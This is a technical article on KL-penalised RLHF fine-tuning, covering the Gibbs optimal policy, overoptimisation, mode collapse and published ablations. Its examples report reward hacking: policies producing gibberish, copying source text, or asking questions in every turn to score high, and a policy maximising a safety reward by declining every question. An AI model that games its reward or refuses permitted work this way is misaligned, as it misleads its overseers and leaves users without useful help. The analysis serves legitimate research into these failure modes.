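# KL-regularised fine-tuning against a reward model: why it avoids performance collapse, and the gap it left in theory

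## The training objective, the KL penalty and three kinds of collapse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of its output. Human labellers compare responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Most RLHF implementations still subtract a penalty from the score, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). The penalty grows as the model drifts from its original version. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name KL-regularised fine-tuning.

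Researchers have asked whether the KL penalty protects the model when the learned score is wrong, and whether it lets a learner improve faster from fresh human feedback. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, but the literature has often confused them.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a *policy*, written π(y|x). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the best-known version of the fine-tuning pipeline, which they used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' example answers to about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of a supervised model like this usually serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref, and the KL penalty measures how far the trained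 policy drifts from it. Next, the contractors ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a *reward model* to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Last, they trained the policy against the reward model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using 31,000 prompts without human labels.

The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge prefers response i to response j depends only on the difference:

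P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training the reward model maximises the probability of the choices people made. For a preferred response y_c and a rejected one y_r, the loss is −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

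Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) also set the scale, normalising scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. The scale matters because fine-tuning trades the scores off against the KL penalty.

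The learned score is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for a *true reward*, the quality that people want, and can differ from it for many reasons. One is that the labels can be unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. Another is that a reward model learns from the kinds of text in its training comparisons, so its scores may be inaccurate on other kinds.

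### The penalized reward

Ziegler and colleagues therefore did not train their policy, a version of GPT-2, on r alone. They used

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The *penalty coefficient* β sets the price of drift. Averaged over the responses that the policy itself produces, the second term becomes β times the KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. Its average under the trained policy is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because B's log-ratio is negative, a sampled B earns a small bonus, although the average can never fall below zero. Swapping the two distributions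 gives 0.511 nats. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one.

Because of the direction of the divergence, the penalty is largest where the policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce. If the reference policy had given B a probability of only 0.01 and training raised it to 0.5, the divergence would be 1.61 nats. A reward model trained on comparisons of the reference policy's responses has few examples of such text in its training data.

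Now give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, go back to the even-handed reference policy, and set β to 0.5. The reference policy itself earns 0.5. The 0.9/0.1 policy earns 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.716. A policy that always answers A earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.653, so total commitment to the better response loses to a mixture. (The best mixture has an exact formula, the Gibbs policy.)

With real text nobody can sum over all possible responses. The training code samples a response, computes its log-probability under both models and takes the difference, which is right on average. This also allows the penalty to fall on single tokens, the word pieces from which a model builds its text. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the log-ratio splits in the same way. In the PPO implementation of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), each token y_t receives

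−β (log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)),

and the reward model's score arrives only at the last one. *Back to Basics* (2024) has the same arrangement. Take a response of three tokens with log-ratios 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2, a score of 1.2 and β = 0.05. The tokens receive −0.005, −0.025 and 1.21. The total is 1.18, exactly what the formula for whole responses gives, but the algorithm now has a record of where in the response the drift occurred.

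### A fixed price or a fixed budget

The simplest choice is to hold β constant. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested values from 0.01 to 0.05 and settled on 0.05 for most reward models and 0.0325 for larger ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that Anthropic used 0.001. These values are not directly comparable across projects, because a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely needs twice the β for the same effect.

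A constant β fixes the price of drift and leaves the amount open. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they turned the arrangement around and fixed a *KL budget*, the amount of divergence that training may use, with a controller that moves β toward whatever value holds the policy there. At each step the controller computes the relative error

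e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL,

clips it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e.

With a target of 8 nats and a measured divergence of 12, the raw error is 0.5. The clip cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 8.4 nats, the error would be 0.05 and β would rise by 0.5%. Because the clip limits the rise to 2% per step, β would take about 35 steps to double even if the policy were far above the target. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in one experiment on 24-token continuations. Spread evenly, that is a third of a nat per token, which means the policy typically gives each token it samples about 1.4 times the probability that the reference policy would. Over the whole continuation, the factor is close to 3,000. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, most recent implementations have gone back to a fixed coefficient.

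### Two anchors

PPO has its own limit on policy changes, which is easily confused with the KL penalty. The algorithm generates a batch of responses with the current policy, stores that policy as π_old, and then takes one or more gradient steps on the batch. For each token, it computes the ratio π(y_t)/π_old(y_t) and estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better the token turned out than expected. A token's gradient drops to zero once its ratio rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative.

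This limit, called clipping, restricts change relative to π_old, the policy before the current batch, whereas the KL penalty discourages change relative to π_ref, the model before reinforcement learning began. π_old moves with the policy after every batch while π_ref stays fixed, so changes within the clipping limit can add up quickly. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability grew by a fifth in every batch would go from 1% to about 95% in 25 batches without crossing the limit. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same point about theoretical algorithms that anchor each update to the last round's policy. Each step stays small, but the reward dominates the final policy as if the objective had no regularisation.

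Terminology makes the confusion worse. One variant of PPO, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls PPO-penalty, replaces clipping with a KL penalty toward the previous policy, so "the KL penalty in PPO" can mean that penalty or the one toward π_ref. In practice, the penalty toward π_ref is often the main constraint on the policy. Lambert points out that many language-model runs take a single gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. But the reasoning recipe DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, and the open model Tülu 3 used four update iterations at its smaller sizes, though only one at its largest.

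### Three failures under one name

The word "collapse" is often used for whatever the KL penalty is supposed to prevent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states that training without the penalty can collapse onto narrow, high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. This description combines two different failures, loss of diversity and exploitation of the reward model's errors, and there is also a third.

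*Distribution collapse* is the concentration of the policy on a few high-scoring outputs, with a loss of diversity and fluency. It can happen even when the reward model is accurate. Expected reward has no term for variety, so if one response scores even slightly above the rest, the policy that maximises expected reward gives that response every time. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a safety reward, which a policy tends to maximise by declining every question. Stiennon and colleagues had this failure in mind when they described the KL penalty as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping probability spread out. The policy can lose fluency in the same way. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which made it part of the definition of the task.

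*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It happens because the two rewards differ. Lambert reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each part. They optimised a policy against the first model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer came with gains on the second. The second model is also a proxy, trained on data from the same source, so this test would not reveal errors that both models share. An overoptimised policy can still give many different answers that all contain the same flattering padding.

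The model can also lose abilities it learned earlier, a loss many authors call the *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues saw performance fall below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these losses by a method separate from the KL penalty, mixing in updates that raise the probability of the original pretraining text. Drift from the initial model does seem to be related to the loss of abilities. In work by Shenfeld and colleagues that Lambert summarises, the KL divergence between the initial and the trained model predicted how much the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96 across several kinds of fine-tuning. However, they averaged over the initial model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. The finding is also a correlation, so adding a penalty to a given run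 might prevent less forgetting than it suggests.

A drop in benchmark scores doesn't show whether the policy's outputs have become less varied, and the reward model may no longer be accurate even if the outputs are still varied. Anyone claiming that the KL penalty prevents one of these failures therefore has to say which one they measured.

### Online, offline and the frozen reward model

The term "online" has a similar problem. In the *online setting* of learning theory, the learner gets fresh feedback on its own current outputs and updates its reward estimate as it goes. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in rounds. In each round, a prompt arrives, the learner responds, and it receives a noisy measurement of the true reward for that response. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall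 from the best policy over all rounds. Xiong and colleagues study a version in batches, where a human preference between two responses replaces the numerical measurement. In the *offline setting*, the learner has only a fixed set of feedback collected beforehand.

Xiong and colleagues call PPO against a frozen reward model "offline PPO", because the reward model's scores all derive from comparisons that people made earlier. The policy keeps generating new responses and receiving scores for them, which is why practitioners commonly call the algorithm online, but these responses and scores add no information about what people want. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy can find that answer and keep producing it without anyone correcting the score.

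Real projects fall between the purely offline and fully online settings. Ziegler and colleagues tested both offline and online training. In the online runs, they kept collecting labels on the policy's new outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the offline policy's 71% of the time, but there was hardly any difference on the simpler style tasks. Stiennon and colleagues say that they moved "entirely to the offline setting", by which they mean alternating between large batches of labelling and retraining on everything collected so far. Because their new comparisons included the current policy's outputs, a theorist would call this online learning in batches. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat their reward modelling and reinforcement learning steps, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised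 models and only some from the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Papers use η in opposite ways, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a result. Theory papers, including that of Zhao and colleagues, often write the objective as reward minus (1/η) times the KL divergence, so β = 1/η and a large η means a weak penalty. For example, a β of 0.05 is an η of 20. Xiong and colleagues use η for the penalty weight itself, so in their formulas a small η means a weak penalty. From here on, η always means 1/β, and their coefficient appears as β.

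## What the penalty does to the best possible policy

For a fixed prompt, the penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref).

The policy with the highest J has an exact formula, so we can work out how the penalty affects a perfect optimiser without training one. A real training run may stop well before that optimum, or miss it.

### Deriving the Gibbs policy

Multiply each response's reference probability by e^(ηr(y)), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

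π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(ηr(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(ηr(y)).

This is the *Gibbs policy*. To see that no other policy beats it, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = (1/η) [log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z].

Now put this expression into J and write out the KL term as well:

J(π) = (1/η) Σ_y π(y) [log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z − log π(y) + log π_ref(y)].

The two log π_ref terms cancel. What remains is

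J(π) = (1/η) [log Z − KL(π‖π*)].

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The Gibbs policy is therefore the only optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) KL(π‖π*).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a proof along these lines, and the recent proofs about online learning use the same identity. The divergence in that identity is the policy's divergence from the optimum, whereas the penalty measures its divergence from the reference policy.

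The earlier example starts with two equally likely answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5, so η = 2. The Gibbs policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.881 and scores 0.717 after the penalty. The 0.9/0.1 policy is almost optimal at 0.716, while always giving the better answer scores 0.653. The divergence of that last policy from the Gibbs policy is −ln 0.881 = 0.127 nats, and multiplying it by β gives the 0.064 difference between their scores.

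### Limits on how far a response can move

Without the penalty, an optimal policy always gives a top-scoring response. If several responses tie for the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good. The penalty breaks this tie, and as η grows, the Gibbs policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the top-scoring responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

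At any finite η, the optimal policy can raise or lower a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(η(r_max − r_min)), because Z is an average of e^(ηr) under the reference policy and so lies between e^(ηr_min) and e^(ηr_max). If rewards range from 0 to 1, that factor is 7.4 at η = 2. At η = 20, which corresponds to the common setting β = 0.05, it is 485 million, so the bound guarantees very little.

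A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, because their output layer gives every token some probability, but multiplying by the reference probability also holds back responses that are merely rare. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, argues that this limits exploration to what the reference model already tends to produce. The limit is useful when the rare responses are bad, but it holds back good ones too.

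### One overrated response in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is useless, B is good, and C is harmful, but the reward model gives C the highest score. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001.

At η = 1, the three weights are 0.70, 0.299 × e = 0.813 and 0.001 × e³ = 0.020. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 1.533, gives the second row of the table.

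| η | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL from reference (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.530 | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.667 | 0.122 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.905 | 6.04 | 2.81 | −1.72 |

The proxy reward rises from row to row because its rate of increase with η equals its variance under the current Gibbs policy, which is never negative. The true reward changes at a rate equal to the *covariance* of the two rewards, which can have either sign. At first, most of the variation is between A and B, where the two rewards agree. The covariance reaches zero at about η = 1.44, where the true reward peaks at 0.55 and C has a probability of only 3.7%. Above about η = 2.2, the optimum has a lower true reward than the untrained reference policy, but neither this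 point nor the peak can be identified from the proxy column.

So the penalty delays exploitation of the error but does not prevent it. The delay grows only logarithmically with how rare C is under the reference policy. C overtakes B when e^(2η) exceeds the ratio of B's reference probability to C's, here 299, at η = 2.85. If C were a thousand times rarer, it would still overtake B at η = 6.30. The true reward would keep climbing toward 1 as the penalty weakened only if the reference policy never produced C.

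Trained models show the same rise and fall in experiments where the true reward is known. The error in this example is also of a mild kind, because the proxy reward has an upper limit. Heavy-tailed errors can do damage even at a small KL divergence.

### The penalty as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the Gibbs formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(ηr(y)) is the weight of the evidence, and the Gibbs policy is the posterior.

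Korbak and colleagues start from distribution collapse. They argue that better exploration would not prevent it, because the unpenalised optimum is the same even if training tries every possible text equally often. They cite reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. In their view, a full distribution is useful even to someone who wants only one summary of one document, because the model can then also indicate how uncertain it is.

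For the Bayesian derivation, they introduce a yes-or-no variable O and set the probability of "yes" for a text y to e^(r(y)). The reward must then never be positive. Subtracting a constant from any bounded reward achieves this without changing the Gibbs policy. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | O = yes) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)) / Z,

which is the Gibbs policy at η = 1. In one of their examples, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the posterior is the reference model's distribution conditioned on inoffensive text. Say the reference policy gives two texts a probability of 0.5 each, and they have a 90% and a 30% chance of being inoffensive. Z is 0.6, and the posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

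With real text, nobody can calculate Z. *Variational inference* gets around this by choosing a distribution that can be trained, π, and raising a lower bound on log Z:

log Z = log Σ_y π(y) [π_ref(y) e^(r(y)) / π(y)]
≥ Σ_y π(y) log [π_ref(y) e^(r(y)) / π(y)]
= Σ_y π(y) r(y) − KL(π‖π_ref).

The second line follows from Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). The last line is the RLHF objective at η = 1. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), as in the shortfall identity, so maximising the penalised reward and fitting the posterior are the same task. Korbak and colleagues give the derivation for β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for any β.

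η sets how heavily the evidence counts. At η = 2, the two texts have weights of 0.9² and 0.3², and the posterior moves to 0.9 and 0.1, as if two independent judges had approved the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the evidence. At β = 0.05, the optimum counts the reward model's score twenty times. Agreement among twenty independent judges might justify such confidence, but here a single model's mistakes are counted twenty times, which is why response C came to dominate.

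The Bayesian reading is a better argument against distribution collapse than against overoptimisation. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and explicitly set aside its vulnerability to exploitation. They argue that RLHF succeeds because of the KL term rather than reward maximisation, since reinforcement learning degenerates without the term, while methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. That comparison supports having a target distribution, but it doesn't show that an explicit penalty is the only way to stay near the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence.

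They also admit that their account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in Anthropic's training runs. The Gibbs formula does produce that pattern in the simple case where scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is σ, the Gibbs policy raises the mean score by ησ² at a divergence of η²σ²/2, so the gain is σ√(2 KL). But this result compares the optima at different values of η, and a training run may not pass through them.

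The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Rejection sampling, for example, reaches the Gibbs policy without training, by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability e^(η(r(y) − r_max)). At η = 4 in the three-response example, this would keep about one draw in 900. If a trained model's outputs lack variety, the target may be narrow, or training may have failed to reach a broader one.

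### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target is often narrow. A *mode* here is a cluster of similar high-scoring answers, and *mode collapse* is the loss of all but one or a few of them. Dividing one Gibbs probability by another removes Z:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + η [r(y₁) − r(y₂)].

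A difference in reward thus has an exponential effect on the odds. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, more than 10^43. The optimal policy then puts nearly all its probability on one answer, even though the objective includes a KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the compatible point that the reward term creates the pressure to collapse and the KL term only opposes it, so the strength of the KL term needs careful tuning.

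*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too, and so it "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The mathematics is correct if "support" means any probability above zero, but that includes responses with a probability of 10^−43, which will never be sampled in practice.

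Korbak and colleagues are right that a KL coefficient β above zero stops the exact optimum from becoming a single text. Whether the optimum keeps useful variety depends on how the reward gap divided by β compares with the log-ratio of the reference probabilities. If two good answers are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by 0.5 in reward, a β of 0.5 makes the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a β of 0.05 makes it 22,000 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two high-reward modes. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.13, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

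Their second case concerns equal rewards, as in mathematics training where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. The reward term drops out of the ratio, so at every β two correct answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. But the optimum keeps the reference policy's variety among correct answers, even though it doesn't add to it.

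Dymetman's ideal is almost the same distribution. His *filtered model* is the reference policy conditioned on being correct, and the Gibbs policy approaches it as β goes to zero. Of all fully correct distributions, it has the smallest divergence from the reference. That divergence is −log of the reference policy's accuracy, or 2.3 nats for a policy that is right 10% of the time. The effect of a given β also depends on the model's starting accuracy. To reach 90% accuracy at the optimum, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45.

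### When training misses the target

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave it a reward of 1 for either answer in the correct format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. Under their formula, the optimum keeps the original odds when rewards are equal, so these runs missed the optimum unless the original model almost never said 2.

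The shortfall identity suggests why that is easy to do. Suppose 70% of the original model's correct answers were 1 and 30% were 2, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.001. A policy that always answers 1 correctly falls short of the optimum by about 0.001 × ln(1/0.7), or 0.0004. One that always answers 2 correctly falls short by only 0.0012. The penalty favours the 70/30 mixture, but so weakly that sampling noise could easily hide the difference.

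A further reason, Dymetman proposes, is that the model may be unable to represent the target. A neural network can easily memorise one correct answer, but it may not be able to spread probability over all correct answers in the right proportions. He tested this on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy conditioned its last token only on the middle one, not the first. It put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at η = 5, and 97% on 000 alone at η = 10.

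The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. A policy of this type that is always correct can produce at most three different sequences, one for each middle token, so becoming always correct required some narrowing. But a policy that produces all three scores higher on the penalized objective than one that produces only 000, because it is equally correct and diverges less from the reference. The final narrowing to 000 must therefore come from gradient ascent settling on a worse solution. The policy of this type that best covered the filtered model, as measured by the forward KL divergence KL(target‖π), had more variety but was correct only 39% of the time.

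Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence makes the policy concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others. The usual objective minimises the *reverse* divergence, KL(π‖π*), which is high when the policy produces text that the target rarely produces. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that this causes the concentration. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore recommends approximating the forward divergence, KL(π*‖π), which is high when the policy misses part of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters mainly when the policy class is too restricted to match the target. A sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same target either way, and if the target has one mode, so will the policy. Dymetman's experiment uses a restricted policy class, so it is consistent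 with both accounts. How closely large language models can match such targets remains unclear.

Reversing the *penalty*, from KL(π‖π_ref) to KL(π_ref‖π), changes the optimum, but the new optimum can also be narrow. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the highest-reward strategy gets at least 1 − ε of the probability once its reward lead reaches β(1 − p)/ε, where p is its probability under π_ref. If p is 30%, a lead of 14β guarantees it at least 95%, compared with 3.8β under the usual penalty. At β = 0.001, 14β is a lead of only 0.014.

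### Choosing a broader target

Changing the reward can broaden a target that is too narrow. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two modes, in which the reward is higher where the reference policy assigns too little probability. With this reward, the Gibbs policy recovers both modes in exactly the desired proportions.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same idea in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a reward threshold and, among the responses above it, takes the one that the reference policy finds most likely as an anchor z. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

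r(z) + (1/η) [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

The bonus for rare responses cancels the reference policy's preference, so all these responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, the policy learned to give the two answers almost equally often in many MARA runs. On creative chat prompts, MARA scored higher than two standard algorithms on a reward model it had not trained against and on all but one measure of diversity.

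MARA relies on the reward model's scores to determine which responses to treat equally. In the three-response example with a threshold of 1, both B and C qualify. At η = 1, each would get a probability of 0.35, and the true reward would be −0.35, compared with 0.50 under the ordinary penalty. The ordinary penalty kept C at 1.3% only because the reference policy rarely produced it, and it would have kept the probability of a rare correct answer low in the same way.

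## Training runs with and without the penalty

The Gibbs formula describes an optimum that a real training run can miss, so only experiments can show whether the penalty helps in practice. The obvious experiment is an *ablation*, which compares a model trained with the penalty to one trained without it. Ablations and sweeps of the coefficient β in 2019 and 2020 helped make the penalty a routine part of RLHF, and later projects ran their own with larger models. Removing the penalty or weakening it too much did damage in nearly all of these experiments, but the kind of damage varied, and other measures might have prevented some of it.

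### Chatbots that learned from recorded conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al. (2019) wanted chatbots to learn from how people react to them. They put more than 40 dialogue models online, recorded 14,232 exchanges with users, and trained new models on the recordings. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al., who used the penalty in their RLHF work at OpenAI, both cite this paper as a precedent.

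Jaques and colleagues wrote their reward by hand instead of using a learned reward model. It combined signs that the user was enjoying the conversation (positive sentiment, laughter, long messages, long conversations) with points for staying close to the user's meaning and for asking questions. They knew that a bot could easily exploit the points for questions, because asking them doesn't depend on the user.

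Their learning algorithm, Q-learning, estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring, and favours the word with the highest estimate. Estimates contain random errors, so the highest one is usually too high. Suppose ten words are each worth exactly 1, and each estimate is off by 0.5 in a random direction. The highest estimate will almost certainly be 1.5. Trying the word on a real user would reveal the mistake, but these models had only the recordings. The errors also tend to be largest for words that rarely occur in the recordings, so the algorithm drifts toward the text it has the least data on.

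To counter this, the researchers gave each word the reward

r/c + log p(word) − log π(word),

where p is the probability under a pretrained dialogue model and c does the job of β. They called this KL-control. They then put the trained bots online, and 90 crowdworkers rated them on five seven-point scales, which makes the lowest possible total 5 and the highest 35.

| Method | KL penalty | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Total of five scales |
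|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | no | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning with cautious estimates | no | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| Q-learning that picks among the pretrained model's suggestions | no | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 10.58 |
| KL-control | yes | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 13.98 |
| KL-control with a softened maximum | yes | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.67 |
| The same, with several pretrained models averaged | yes | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 14.44 |

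The margins on the totals are between 1.5 and 2 points, so some methods' scores overlap. As a group, the penalised models scored significantly higher than the others (F = 4.781, p < .05). Without the penalty, the models quickly diverged from the pretrained model and kept diverging. The plain Q-learning bot asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" The penalised bots wrote ordinary sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

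The method in the third row of the table chose only among words that the pretrained model proposed, and it still had the lowest total. Jaques and colleagues explain that its value estimates had drifted so far that they were useless for judging realistic text. Staying close to the pretrained model when generating text did not make up for leaving that model out of training.

In a footnote, they report that the reinforcement-learning models drew more of the desired reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but got no better quality ratings. The KL penalty therefore reduced the harm that reinforcement learning did to quality, but did not raise quality above the pretrained model's. Part of that harm came from overestimated values, a problem of learning from recordings. PPO against a reward model has less of this problem, since the reward model scores every response the policy actually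 produces.

### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent in their style tasks. They also wanted it to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. They published samples from a run without the penalty.

The model's task was to continue a book excerpt by 24 tokens in a positive tone. The reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, not from people, and was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. Without the penalty, the model continued three unrelated excerpts with the same string, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". Its average reward was about +8.0, which corresponds to the classifier assigning a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

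The researchers then replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, set to hold entropy at 30 nats, or 1.25 nats per token, which is like choosing each token from three or four equally likely options. The new samples were less uniform but still gibberish, full of words like "instantly" and "tightly", and the score was again about +8.0. Rewarding entropy is the same as penalising divergence from a uniform distribution over all strings of tokens, so the optimum in the Gibbs formula becomes proportional to e^(ηr(y)). Without the factor π_ref(y), nothing in that expression favours English.

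People often credit the penalty with both preventing distribution collapse and keeping text fluent, and this comparison separates the two effects. An entropy bonus can work against distribution collapse, but here only the pull toward a model of natural language could keep the text fluent. However, the comparison uses only a few printed samples and no human ratings. The policy succeeded by the experiment's own measure, since the reward was the classifier's score, but a classifier trained on product reviews gives meaningless scores to strings that no reviewer would write.

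In the same task, they used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to check how close the penalised runs came to the theoretical best. They drew many continuations from the reference policy and reweighted them by e^(r/β) to estimate the Gibbs policy's reward at each divergence. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still well below this estimate. Much longer training closed most of the gap. By the shortfall identity, a policy that exactly matches the optimum's reward and divergence must be the Gibbs policy, so these runs were approaching the Gibbs policy itself.

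Rewards kept rising at larger divergences, but the text became less natural. The researchers could no longer estimate the optimum at those divergences, because the reference policy almost never produces the text that the optimum favours.

### Errors that the penalty let through

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used human labels and kept the penalty on, with β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The policies remained fluent, but they learned to copy. In their summaries, 98% of sentences for news and 71% for Reddit came word for word from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. This result worried the researchers, who suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copied sentences as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate.

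The penalty could do little to prevent this copying, because the pretrained model already copied sometimes. The share of news summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10.4% before training to 77.6% after. An increase of that size can add as little as 1.25 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.12 points of reward, on a scale where the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Even a moderate reward for copying will outweigh it. The penalty could work in the earlier example with three responses because the harmful one started at one in a thousand, whereas copying started at about one in ten.

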